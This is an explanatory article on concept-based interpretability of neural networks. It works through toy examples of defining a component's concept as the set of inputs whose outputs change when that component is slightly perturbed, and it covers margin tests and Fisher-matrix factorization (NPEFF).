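# Concept-based explanation of what neural network components have learned

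## What are components and concepts in a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable constants. During training, a program runs the network on many examples and slightly adjusts the constants until the outputs are right often enough. Nobody specifies what each constant is for, so a network can sort photographs or continue a text very well while its builders have little idea how it does so. Interpretability research tries to find out. Concept-based explanation is the branch of interpretability that describes a network through properties of its inputs, such as textures, shapes or parts of objects. For example, the presence of wheels may be part of the explanation for why a network classifies a picture as a vehicle.

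One way to describe what part of a neural network has learned is to change that part slightly and collect the inputs whose outputs change. Those inputs together are then treated as the part's concept. Researchers have defined "part" in several ways, and have also given different accounts of how a set of inputs can be a concept. These choices lead to different explanations of the same network.

### Classifiers, parameters and gradients

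A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one score for each class. Given a photograph, it might return 4.1 for "cat", 2.3 for "dog" and −1.0 for "car". The prediction is the class with the highest score, here "cat". A language model is also a classifier if we treat every possible next word (or fragment of a word) as a class.

The parameters of a neural network are its adjustable constants. For example, one parameter might be a weight of 0.8, by which the network multiplies the brightness of a single pixel. Even a small language model can have millions of parameters. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes one that has 67 million.

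Networks do much of their work in neurons, which are very simple functions. A ReLU neuron (short for "rectified linear unit") multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds a constant, the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b)$$

With weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1, the input (3, 1) gives 6 − 1 − 1 = 4. The input (1, 3) gives 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, so the neuron outputs zero.

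A gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the output changes as that parameter rises. If the first weight of the same neuron rises from 2 to 2.01, the output on the input (3, 1) goes from 4 to 4.03, a slope of 3. On (1, 3), the total inside the neuron goes from −2 to −1.99, but the output stays at zero, so the slope is zero.

The same small change to a weight can matter for one input and do nothing for another. Bushnaq and colleagues point to silent neurons as one reason to think a network does not use all its parameters on every input. If it did, there would be no separate parts to find, and no point in asking which inputs depend on which part.

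### Components

A component is any part of a network that a researcher can change without changing the rest, such as a single weight, a neuron, a group of neurons, or a direction in the space of all parameters. A decomposition describes a trained network as a collection of components. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) presents decomposition as the first of three steps in reverse engineering a network, followed by describing what each component does and testing the description. A poor decomposition undermines the later steps, because no single description can be right for a component that does several unrelated jobs.

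Neurons are the obvious candidates, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises two examples from Dreyer and colleagues' 2024 work on the image classifier ResNet50. Neuron 1929 responded strongly to lipstick and to wild boars, and neuron 1506 responded to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. *NeuronScope* (2026) plots the text segments that trigger one neuron in the fifth layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available language model. The segments form several well-separated clusters, which a single description of the neuron would hide. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 count that found an average of about 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron among the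 neurons that one team examined in a small language model.

Some neurons have a clear role. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a first-layer neuron in the language model GPT-2 Small that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Calling two triggers "unrelated" also involves some human judgement. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* discusses a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The three appear to have no feature in common, though they may share one that people have no word for. That explanation is hard to defend for neurons in general, given triggers as different as lipstick and wild boars.

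The most popular explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, list another possible explanation, that the network may represent features as mixtures of neurons even when it has no shortage of neurons.

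On either account, the thing to look for is a mixture of neurons. A layer's activations, which are its neurons' outputs on a given input, form a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in this space is a fixed mix, such as 0.6 of one neuron minus 0.8 of another. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 such directions. Their paper *Towards Monosemanticity* reports that these directions separately represent things like DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. There can be more directions than neurons because the directions need not be at right angles to one another.

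Activation directions have given researchers much better units than neurons, but they have two problems. The first is that reconstructing activations from them loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which replacing some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million directions reduced its performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The second, more basic problem is that activations are the values that pass through the network, while the parameters, together with operations like ReLU, transform those values. Sharkey and colleagues therefore object that a list of activation directions describes a mechanism's inputs and outputs but not the mechanism itself.

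Parameter directions are a response to that objection. All the parameters of a network can be written as one long vector. A direction in this space specifies a change to many parameters at once in fixed proportions, and it can cut across neurons and layers. Bushnaq and colleagues look for components of this kind that add up to the whole network. Many different sets of components have the same sum, so the method needs another criterion to choose between them. For example, a toy network with the two parameters (3, 1) is the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 1), which separates the individual weights, but it is also the sum of (2, 2) and (1, −1). *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), an earlier paper in the same line of work, estimates how much each component matters for the output on each input and favours decompositions in which few components matter at a time. Whether a large network has one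 true set of parts is a further question. Bushnaq and colleagues concede in a footnote that one has to accept philosophically that it does before calling any decomposition correct.

### Concepts as sets

The concept "even number" includes 2, 4 and 6 but not 3. When sorting things, we can treat a concept as the set of things it includes, so two rules that pick out the same things count as the same concept.

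For a network, the things to sort are inputs. A concept is then a function that returns 1 for an input that falls under it and 0 for one that does not. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, let the function take any value from 0 to 1:

$$c: \mathcal{X} \to [0,1]$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all possible inputs. A photograph of a whole bicycle might score 1 for "wheel", and one with a sliver of tyre at the edge might score 0.3. A threshold turns the graded version back into a set, such as all inputs that score above 0.5.

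Other definitions are stricter than the set view. Bereska and Gavves treat concepts as groupings by shared properties, such as "tree" or "velocity". Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct unit of information that recurs across contexts, and add that it need not have a natural human description. The set view requires neither a shared property nor a name, so even 37 photographs with nothing in common count as a concept.

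Another drawback of using a set is that it cannot separate two ideas that coincide in the data. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. If every fish in a collection of images is in somebody's hands, "fish" and "fish in hand" have exactly the same members. The advantage of a set is precision. Given the function and the threshold, we can calculate whether an input belongs to the set, and people can argue afterwards about what the members have in common.

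### Tying a concept to a component

The most common way to explain a component is to find what it responds to. Researchers run the network on a large collection of inputs, record the component's response to each, and keep the inputs that produce strong responses, called the component's activating set. A person or a language model then looks for a common theme in this set. Network Dissection, a method from 2017, instead compares the component's responses with image regions that people have already labelled.

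Activating sets are easy to collect but also easy to read too much into. Sharkey and colleagues report that annotators gave dramatically different meanings to the same directions in BERT, a language model, depending on which data set supplied the examples. Worse, strong responses often suggest a plausible theme even for an arbitrarily chosen direction. Sharkey and colleagues attribute many of these problems to the fact that the method only records what correlates with a strong response.

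A second method starts with a concept chosen by a person. In 2018 Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors and a test that uses them, TCAV. As Kůr and colleagues describe it, the user takes a trained classifier, chooses a layer, and supplies inputs labelled for whether some concept, such as "striped", is present. The user then fits a linear rule to separate the two groups by the layer's activations $z$, counting the concept as present when $w \cdot z + \beta > 0$. The vector $w$ is the concept activation vector. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score, such as the score for "zebra", is to moving the activations along $w$. The method was influential, but it can find only concepts that somebody thought of beforehand and labelled. Successful separation also does not show that the network uses the concept, and Barez and colleagues say that methods of this type do not in general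 provide causal evidence. The sensitivity test comes closer to causal evidence because it involves the network's output.

The remaining method defines a component's concept set as the inputs whose outputs change when the component is changed slightly. Matena and Raffel (2023) use a closely related idea in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*. They look for parts of a model that are important for processing a group of examples, and find that the examples in a group usually have an interpretable theme. They assume that a small change in the parameters affects the output on an example only if it disrupts something the model uses for that example. With this approach, nobody has to choose the concepts in advance, and the concepts are linked to the network's output from the start.

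A porch lamp shows how much the activating set and the concept set can differ. The lamp has a motion detector and a daylight sensor. It shines only in the dark, and more brightly the more movement there is. Two ReLU neurons are enough to build it. The detector computes $a = \max(0, m + b)$, where $m$ is the amount of movement and the bias $b$ is −1, so it ignores very faint movement. The lamp's brightness is $\max(0, a - 10d)$, where $d$ is 1 by day and 0 at night. Suppose we raise the detector's bias by 0.01.

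| Scene | Movement | Detector's response | Lamp before | Lamp after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person at night | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.01 |
| Cat at night | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Person by day | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty path at night | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a response above 2 counts as strong, the activating set consists of two scenes, the person at night and the person by day. Anyone looking at those scenes would label the detector "person". The lamp changes in the scenes with the person at night and the cat at night, which suggests the label "something moving in the dark". The two sets share only the person at night. The detector responds to the person just as strongly by day as at night, but by day its response doesn't affect the lamp.

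Both labels are fair. "Person" summarizes what activates the detector on these four scenes at that threshold, and "something moving in the dark" summarizes when the detector affects the lamp. Sharkey and colleagues would prefer both kinds of description for every component. But the person by day is irrelevant to explaining what the lamp does, and the activating set doesn't show this.

The size of the change also matters. Raising the bias by 6 instead of 0.01 changes the lamp in all four scenes. It comes on for an empty path and glows faintly for the person in daylight. The set then contains every scene, so it no longer indicates what the detector is for.

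## How can a concept be defined by the inputs that a small change affects?

Raising the bias of the porch lamp's movement detector by 0.01 changed the brightness in two of the four scenes, and those two scenes were the detector's concept set. Applying this definition to other networks requires deciding how small the change should be and what counts as a change in output, and people can reasonably disagree about both.

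The observation behind the definition dates back to at least 2016, when *Models, networks and algorithmic complexity* pointed out that disturbing one node of a well-trained network affects the output for only some inputs. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) base their method for finding components on a similar assumption about directions in parameter space.

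### The definition

Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the output of a network with parameters $\theta$ on the input $x$. A component is a direction $v$, a list with one number per parameter. For a single weight, the list has a 1 in that weight's place and zeros everywhere else. Adding $\varepsilon$ times $v$ to the parameters gives a slightly different network, and the concept set of $v$ is

$$S(v) = \{\,x \in \mathcal{D} \;:\; d\big(f(x;\theta+\varepsilon v),\, f(x;\theta)\big) > \tau\,\}$$

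where $\mathcal{D}$ is a collection of inputs, $d$ is a distance between two outputs and $\tau$ is a threshold. To find the set, a researcher runs the original and the changed network on every input in $\mathcal{D}$ and keeps the inputs on which the two outputs differ by more than $\tau$.

The changed network in this formula comes from Chrisman and colleagues, who use slightly different notation. They use it to measure how far outputs move but do not define a set. Adding the threshold turns their measurement into a set.

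Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define concepts as sets of data points. They relate this definition to an old philosophical dispute over whether a concept is an abstract entity or its extension, the set of things it applies to. For a neuron, though, they use the set of inputs that activate it, and they count any activation above zero as strong.

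*Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) uses nearly all the elements of the formula, but for the opposite purpose. It calls a family of networks stable if every parameter change up to a given size changes the output on every input by less than a given threshold. For a network in such a family, every concept set at that size and threshold is empty, even if $\mathcal{D}$ includes all possible inputs.

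### A network with two neurons

A very small invented network shows how the formula works. It takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and has two ReLU neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - 1), \qquad \text{score} = h_1 + h_2 - 1$$

The prediction is "positive" if the score is above 0 and "negative" otherwise. The score uses each neuron's output multiplied by its output weight, which is 1. The two output weights are the components. We change each weight by 20% in both directions, to 0.8 and to 1.2, and record the score on six inputs.

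| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score | $h_1$ weight 0.8 | $h_1$ weight 1.2 | $h_2$ weight 0.8 | $h_2$ weight 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (3, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |
| B (0, 3) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| C (2.1, 0) | 1.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.12 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D (0, 2.1) | 0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.12 | 0.32 |
| E (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| F (1.9, 0) | 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.28 | 0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

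Suppose the distance is the difference between the two scores and the threshold is 0.05. Changing the output weight of $h_1$ moves the score by 0.4 on A, 0.22 on C and 0.18 on F, and doesn't affect the other scores, so its concept set is {A, C, F}. Changing the output weight of $h_2$ moves the score by 0.4 on B and 0.22 on D, so its concept set is {B, D}. Input E is in neither set because neither neuron activates on it.

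The score changes by 0.2 times $h_1$, so an input is in the first set whenever $h_1$ is above 0.25, or equivalently, $x_1$ is above 1.25. If $\mathcal{D}$ contained every possible pair of numbers, "$x_1$ is above 1.25" would describe the concept exactly.

In this network the concept sets are the same as the sets that Zhang and colleagues would assign to the two neurons, since $h_1$ is above zero on A, C and F, and $h_2$ is above zero on B and D. They match because both neurons feed directly into the score, whereas the lamp had a later neuron that blocked the detector by day, which made the two kinds of set differ. So for an output weight in the last layer, collecting the inputs whose scores change is an indirect way of collecting the inputs that activate the neuron. The definition is more useful in earlier layers and, as we will see, when only changes of the predicted class count.

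*NeurFlow* (2025) instead defines a neuron's concept as the set of $k$ image patches that activate the neuron most, where the researcher picks $k$. All sets then have the same size, regardless of how many inputs activate each neuron. With $k = 3$, the set for $h_2$ would have to contain B, D and one of four inputs on which $h_2$ does nothing.

### Which change to make

The concept set can depend on which of a neuron's parameters we change. Moving the bias of $h_1$ from −1 to −0.8 or −1.2 shifts the score by 0.2 on each of A, C and F and leaves the other scores unchanged, which gives the same set as before. If we instead add 0.2 directly to the neuron's output, the score rises by 0.2 on all six inputs, including the three on which $h_1$ is inactive, so the concept set contains all six. Suri and Evans (2020) perturb neurons this way in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, and the method is suitable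 for their goal of measuring a classifier's robustness. But adding to the output is a poor way to define concept sets, because the size of the change no longer depends on how the neuron responds to the input.

The sign of the change is arbitrary too. Chrisman and colleagues note that their method is equally likely to return a direction or its opposite. Matena and Raffel (2023), whose method in *NPEFF* also leaves the sign open, try both adding and subtracting each change and report whichever has the more selective effect. A third option is to include an input if either sign changes its output enough. In the example above, both signs give the same set because the score is linear in the output weights. The score is not linear in a parameter before a ReLU, so the two signs can have different effects. On the input (0.9, 0), raising the bias of $h_1$ by 0.2 activates the neuron and adds 0.1 to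 the score, while lowering it by 0.2 does nothing.

The size of the change matters, because a large enough change put every scene into the concept set of the lamp's detector. Chrisman and colleagues tested this on a small network that they had trained to square each of its five inputs. Moving the network's parameters along one component mostly changed its predictions for inputs that relied on that component. When they moved the parameters much further, other predictions also began to shift, although the relevant ones still changed far more.

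In the two-neuron network, the size $\varepsilon$ and the threshold $\tau$ matter only through their ratio, since an input is a member when $h_1$ exceeds $\tau/\varepsilon$. The set is {A, C, F} for any ratio below 0.9. It loses F at 0.9, C at 1.1, and its last member, A, at 2. Our ratio was 0.25, so the result does not depend on the exact values of 20% and 0.05. This check is useful for any concept set, because a set whose members change when $\varepsilon$ changes slightly deserves less trust.

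The size $\varepsilon$ determines how large a change is only once we fix the length of $v$. Chrisman and colleagues give every direction a length of 1. Matena and Raffel scale changes to a length of 0.1 when they test how selective their language-model components are, and to 0.3 when they try to correct a model's mistakes. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) compares adding the same small number to every weight in a group with multiplying every weight in the group by the same factor. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) changes activations instead of parameters. It moves them by one standard deviation along each direction, so the change is larger along directions where they normally vary more.

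These schemes can give different results for networks that behave identically. Suppose we shrink $h_1$ to a fifth of its size and raise its output weight from 1 to 5. The score for every possible input stays the same. A 20% change to the output weight has the same effects as before, so it still gives {A, C, F}. But a fixed change of 0.2 now moves the score by only 0.08 on A, 0.044 on C and 0.036 on F, so with the threshold at 0.05 the set shrinks to {A}. It seems wrong for a concept to depend on how the same computation is split between $h_1$ and its output weight, which is a reason to prefer proportional changes. However, a proportional change has no effect on a weight of zero. If the components add up to the whole network, as in the decompositions that Bushnaq and colleagues look for, a natural compromise is to take $v$ to be the component at its full size, so that $\varepsilon = 0.2$ strengthens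 the whole component by 20%.

### When an output has changed

Most classifiers turn their scores into probabilities, and then the usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Chrisman and colleagues use it for a language model and an image classifier, and use a normalised squared error for toy networks that output plain numbers. Matena and Raffel use KL divergence throughout, and rely on a standard approximation for small changes:

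$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\, v^{\top} F(x)\, v$$

Here $F(x)$ is the Fisher information matrix, which is computed from gradients and describes how sensitive the predicted probabilities on input $x$ are to small changes in the parameters. The formula implies that halving $\varepsilon$ cuts a KL divergence to about a quarter, whereas a difference in scores is only roughly halved, so a threshold that suits one size of change will not suit another.

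The choice of distance can also change which inputs are members. If we convert the score of the two-neuron network into a probability with the standard logistic function, raising the output weight of $h_1$ by 20% gives KL divergences of about 0.015 on A, 0.006 on C and 0.004 on F. With the old threshold of 0.05 the set is empty, and with a threshold of 0.003 it is {A, C, F} again. For a new input (10, 0), the same change raises the score from 8 to 9.8, far more than for any of the others. But the network already gave "positive" a probability of 99.97%, so the KL divergence is only about 0.0003, and the input with the strongest response to $x_1$ is left out of the concept.

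Some threshold is necessary because changing a component rarely affects only the inputs that match it. Chrisman and colleagues decomposed a toy network that squeezes five features into two hidden dimensions, which forces them to overlap. Moving the parameters along one component mainly changed the outputs on inputs that contained the matching feature, but it also slightly affected inputs whose features overlapped with it. With a threshold of zero, those inputs would count as full members of the concept. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) mentions a similar problem with RCAV, a sensitivity measure that records only whether a class prediction went up or down. Because RCAV counts a tiny change as much as a large one, the seemingly irrelevant concepts in its results may have very little impact.

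A researcher can also avoid a fixed threshold by ranking the inputs. Matena and Raffel changed each component and compared the effect on the 128 examples most strongly associated with it to the effect on 10,000 random examples. In a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, changing the median component produced an average KL divergence about 7.6 times as high on its own examples as on the random ones. This is good evidence that the components are selective. But the changes also affected the random examples, so any sharp line between members and non-members of a concept is partly the researcher's choice.

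Keeping the sizes of the changes, instead of using a sharp cutoff, gives a graded concept, which Kůr and colleagues allow. Dividing each score change by the largest one gives A a membership of 1, C 0.55 and F 0.45.

The concept set also depends on the last choice, the data. The two neurons in the example do the same job for their respective inputs, but one has three members in its concept set and the other has two, only because the six inputs include F (1.9, 0) and not its mirror image, (0, 1.9). Missing data can also hide a real difference between components. For example, one component might raise both output weights together, while another raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount. On the six inputs, both have the concept set {A, B, C, D, F} because no input activates both neurons. Adding the input (2, 2), which activates both, would distinguish the components. The first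 changes that input's score, while the second's two changes cancel out.

### Changes of score and changes of label

All the concept sets so far have been score-change sets, which contain the inputs whose numerical output changes enough. A label-change set contains only the inputs whose predicted class changes. It fits the same formula if the distance is 1 when the two predicted classes differ and 0 when they agree, with any threshold between 0 and 1.

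*Unified dynamics of training, learning, inference, and reinforcement in neural networks* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a parameter update moves an output from 0.1 below its cut-off to 0.1 above it, switching the answer from incorrect to correct. The output changes smoothly, and the answer switches abruptly only because it depends on a cut-off. A cut-off can also apply to an internal feature instead of a predicted class. For example, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* counts a "flip" whenever a disturbance turns one of these features on or off.

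In the table for the two-neuron network, an input's label changes when its score crosses zero. Lowering the output weight of $h_1$ moves C's score from 0.1 to −0.12, so its label turns negative. Raising the weight moves F's score from −0.1 to 0.08, so its label turns positive. No other label changes, so the label-change set of $h_1$ is {C, F}. The label-change set of $h_2$ is {D}, because D's label turns negative when the output weight of $h_2$ is lowered.

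The sign of the weight change affects the label-change sets, although it did not affect the score-change sets. If we had only raised the two weights, the label-change set of $h_1$ would have been {F}, and that of $h_2$ would have been empty.

Changing $h_1$ moves input A's score more than any other input's, but A is missing from the label-change set because its score is 1 and a change of 0.4 is too small to change its label. The two sets therefore suggest different descriptions of $h_1$. The score-change set consists of inputs with a large $x_1$, whereas the label-change set consists of inputs with $x_1$ close to 2. Among all inputs with $x_2$ below 1, the label changes when $x_1$ is between about 1.83 and 2.25.

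The decision boundary for those inputs lies at 2. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) defines the boundary as the inputs for which an arbitrarily small change can switch the prediction. Label-change sets cluster around the boundary, but an input close to it is not necessarily in the set. D is as close as C, but changing the output weight of $h_1$ does not affect D's score because $h_1$ contributes nothing to it.

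A label-change set is also not always part of the score-change set. With a score threshold of 0.3 instead of 0.05, the score-change set of $h_1$ would be {A}, which shares no members with the label-change set {C, F}. Which set is more useful depends on the question. The label-change set suits someone who wants to know which loan applications a component could change from approval to refusal. It provides very little information about the applications that the network approves by a wide margin, even if they all rely on the component.

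### The margin test

We can often predict whether a label will change without running the changed network. The margin $m$ is the predicted class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. For the two-neuron network, we can give "negative" a constant score of 0, so the margin is the score's distance from zero. The margin is positive before the change, and the label changes if the margin drops below zero.

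For a small change, the new margin is approximately the old margin plus the size of the change times the slope:

$$m(x;\theta+\varepsilon v) \;\approx\; m(x;\theta) + \varepsilon\,\nabla_\theta m(x;\theta)\cdot v$$

The product $\nabla_\theta m \cdot v$ is the margin's gradient along $v$, the rate at which the margin grows as the parameters move in that direction. The right-hand side falls below zero when $-\varepsilon\,\nabla_\theta m\cdot v$ is greater than $m$. If we allow changes of either sign, one of the two signs always reduces the margin, and the condition becomes

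$$\varepsilon\,\big|\nabla_\theta m(x;\theta)\cdot v\big| \;>\; m(x;\theta)$$

The label changes if the size of the parameter change times the slope of the margin (the gap between two scores) exceeds the margin. This test is first-order, meaning it treats the margin as a straight line. The slope is similar to the sensitivity in TCAV, which *E-TCAV* (2026) also writes as a gradient along a vector, but TCAV uses the gradient of a class score with respect to activations rather than the gradient of the margin with respect to parameters.

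For the output weights of the example, the steepness of the margin is simply the neuron's output, $h_1$ or $h_2$.

| Input | Margin | 0.2 × $h_1$ | 0.2 × $h_2$ | Label changes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | neither weight |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | neither weight |
| C | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0 | the weight of $h_1$ |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 0.22 | the weight of $h_2$ |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | neither weight |
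| F | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0 | the weight of $h_1$ |

The test recovers {C, F} and {D} exactly because the scores change linearly with a weight in the last layer. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) prove a result of this kind for replacing the last layer's weight matrix with a simpler approximation. The predicted class changes whenever the replacement reduces the margin by more than its original value. They measure the margin from the correct class instead of the predicted one, but these are the same class on inputs that the network classifies correctly.

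With three or more classes, a test that compares the predicted class only with its nearest rival can miss a change in the prediction. Suppose the scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.9 for "dog" and 1.8 for "fox", and a component affects only the score for "fox". The gap between "cat" and "dog" has a slope of zero along that component, so the test detects no effect. But if the change adds 0.3 to "fox", the prediction becomes "fox". Applying the test to the gap between the predicted class and each of its rivals avoids this problem.

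Neurons that are just short of firing cause a harder problem. On the input (0.95, 1.98), the total inside $h_1$ is −0.05, so the neuron outputs zero, and $h_2$ brings the score to −0.02. The slope of the margin along the bias of $h_1$ is zero, so the test gives no label change for any $\varepsilon$. But raising the bias by 0.2 activates the neuron, raises the score to 0.13 and makes the prediction positive. In a deep network, a change to an early layer passes through many such abrupt changes in slope. When the test disagrees with the changed network's output, the output is correct because the definition refers to actual outputs.

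The test takes much less computation than finding concept sets directly. For 1,000 components, with a positive and a negative change to each, the direct method requires running 2,000 changed networks on every input. With two classes, the test needs one gradient per input, from which a researcher can calculate the slope along each component by multiplying and adding. A sensible compromise is to use the test to pick out likely members, then run the changed network on those and on a random sample of the rest.

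Dividing the margin by its steepness gives the smallest change that would flip an input's label. For the output weight of $h_1$, this is about 9% on C, 11% on F and 50% on A. Suri and Evans similarly define a neuron's sensitivity as the smallest change to its output that alters the prediction. In the last layer, this sensitivity equals the gap between two class scores divided by the difference between the neuron's weights for those classes. Knowing the smallest change for each input is more informative than having a single label-change set, because we can then work out the set for any size of change. For example, the set for $h_1$ contains C but not F for a 10% change, and is empty for a 5% change.

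Evans and Tanner also prove a bound that does not treat the margin as a straight line and that covers changes to several layers at once. A parameter change of length $\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert$ can alter the prediction only if

$$m \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\; L\, \lVert\Delta\theta\rVert$$

where $L$ is a limit on how far the scores can move per unit of parameter change. If we let only the two output weights vary, $L$ is 2 on input A. A change of length 0.2 then gives about 0.57 on the right-hand side, which is less than A's margin of 1, so no such change can flip A, whatever its direction. The bound is cautious. It rules out flipping A with any change shorter than about 0.35, while the shortest change that really works has a length of 0.5. For C the right-hand side is about 0.31, well above the margin of 0.1, so the bound leaves the matter open. For large networks, the difficulty is finding $L$. Evans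 and Tanner estimate it in their experiments, and if an estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

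## How are components found together with the inputs they affect?

To find a concept set, we need a component to start from, and in a real network nobody knows in advance which components to try. If we knew which inputs the network processes in the same way, we could average their gradients to get a direction in parameter space, but we don't know these groups either. Researchers therefore look for components and inputs together, and prefer components that affect few inputs when changed slightly.

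If only the output weights of the two-neuron network can vary, the gradient of the score on an input is $(h_1, h_2)$, which is (2, 0) on A, (0, 2) on B and (0, 0) on E. Treating each output weight as a component gives the concept sets {A, C, F} and {B, D}, with five memberships. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) cover the same parameter space, but each affects A, B, C, D and F, giving ten memberships. A method that favors fewer memberships will therefore choose the separate weights.

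The choice also depends on the data. On the input (2, 2), both neurons output 1, so the gradient is (1, 1). If every input were like this, the direction (1, 1) alone could account for all of them, while the separate weights would need two memberships per input.

Gradient clustering, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, is the simplest method of this kind. It computes one gradient per input and sorts the inputs into groups with similar gradients, so each input belongs to exactly one group. Matena and Raffel object that several parts of a network usually influence an output, for example when a text has more than one plausible continuation, so they designed Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization (NPEFF) to give each input several components. NPEFF dates from 2023, but the experiments described here come from the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*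 in 2026.

### The Fisher matrix

NPEFF represents each input by its Fisher matrix, the $F(x)$ in the approximation of KL divergence for small changes. It has one row and one column per parameter. With $\delta$ as the whole parameter change, the approximation and the matrix are:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F(x)\,\delta, \qquad F(x) = \sum_y p(y|x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(y|x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(y|x)^{\top}$$

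For each class $y$, we take the gradient of its log probability and compute the outer product of that gradient with itself. The Fisher matrix is the average of these outer products, weighted by the class probabilities.

The simplest case is a classifier with two classes whose only parameter is its logit, the number that the logistic function turns into a probability $p$. Raising the logit changes $\log p$ at a rate of $1-p$ and $\log(1-p)$ at a rate of $-p$. The matrix then has a single entry:

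$$F = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

At a probability of 0.5, $F$ is 0.25, so moving the logit by 0.2 gives a divergence of ½ × 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.005. At a probability of 0.99, $F$ is 0.0099, and the same movement gives a divergence of about 0.0002. The same change in the logit therefore has about 25 times as much effect at a probability of 0.5 as at 0.99. This is also why the input (10, 0) was no longer in the concept set of $h_1$ when we measured changes by KL divergence.

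In a larger network with two classes, a parameter change affects the prediction through the logit, so the matrix becomes $F(x) = p(1-p)\,g\,g^{\top}$, where $g$ is the gradient of the logit. On input A of the two-neuron network, $g$ is (2, 0) and $p$ is about 0.73. Raising the output weight of $h_1$ by 0.2 should give a divergence of about 0.016, and the actual divergence when we run the changed network is 0.015.

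With more than two classes, the Fisher matrix contains information that the gradient for the predicted class lacks. Suppose a component shifts probability from "dog" to "fox" and leaves the predicted class, "cat", at 60%. The gradient of the log-probability of "cat" is zero along that component, but the Fisher matrix still reflects the change.

The main difficulty is the size of the Fisher matrices. For a network with 360 million parameters, one matrix has about 130 quadrillion entries. Matena and Raffel store one scaled gradient per class, which determines the matrix without their having to write it out. They compress each gradient to between 8,000 and 16,000 numbers by adding up randomly chosen entries with random signs, which approximately preserves the products between gradients that the method needs. When there are too many classes to store a gradient for each, they use 8 or 16 random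 mixtures of the classes.

### Splitting the matrices into components

NPEFF scales every Fisher matrix to a size of 1 and looks for a limited number of directions $h_j$ that can approximately rebuild all of them:

$$\frac{F(x_i)}{\lVert F(x_i)\rVert} \approx \sum_j W_{ij}\, h_j h_j^{\top}, \qquad W_{ij} \ge 0$$

The directions are the components, and the coefficient $W_{ij}$ measures how much component $j$ contributes to the network's sensitivity on input $i$. Ranking the inputs by their coefficients for one component shows which inputs depend on it most. The coefficients cannot be negative because every component adds sensitivity.

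The method starts with random directions and coefficients. It adjusts only the directions for the first 1,000 steps, then both for the next 3,000, to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. The delay in adjusting the coefficients is necessary because each update multiplies a coefficient by a correction factor. This factor can be zero when the directions fit badly, and a coefficient that reaches zero stays there.

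If the reconstruction were exact, moving the parameters by $\varepsilon$ along $h_j$ would produce a divergence of at least $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2 \lVert F(x_i)\rVert W_{ij}$. Because the matrices are scaled, the coefficient $W_{ij}$ leaves out the factor $\lVert F(x_i)\rVert$, which is tiny when the network is very confident, so such an input can rank highest for a component and still fall outside its concept set. Without the scaling, though, a few inputs with very large matrices would dominate the decomposition, and Matena and Raffel find that those inputs are usually atypical.

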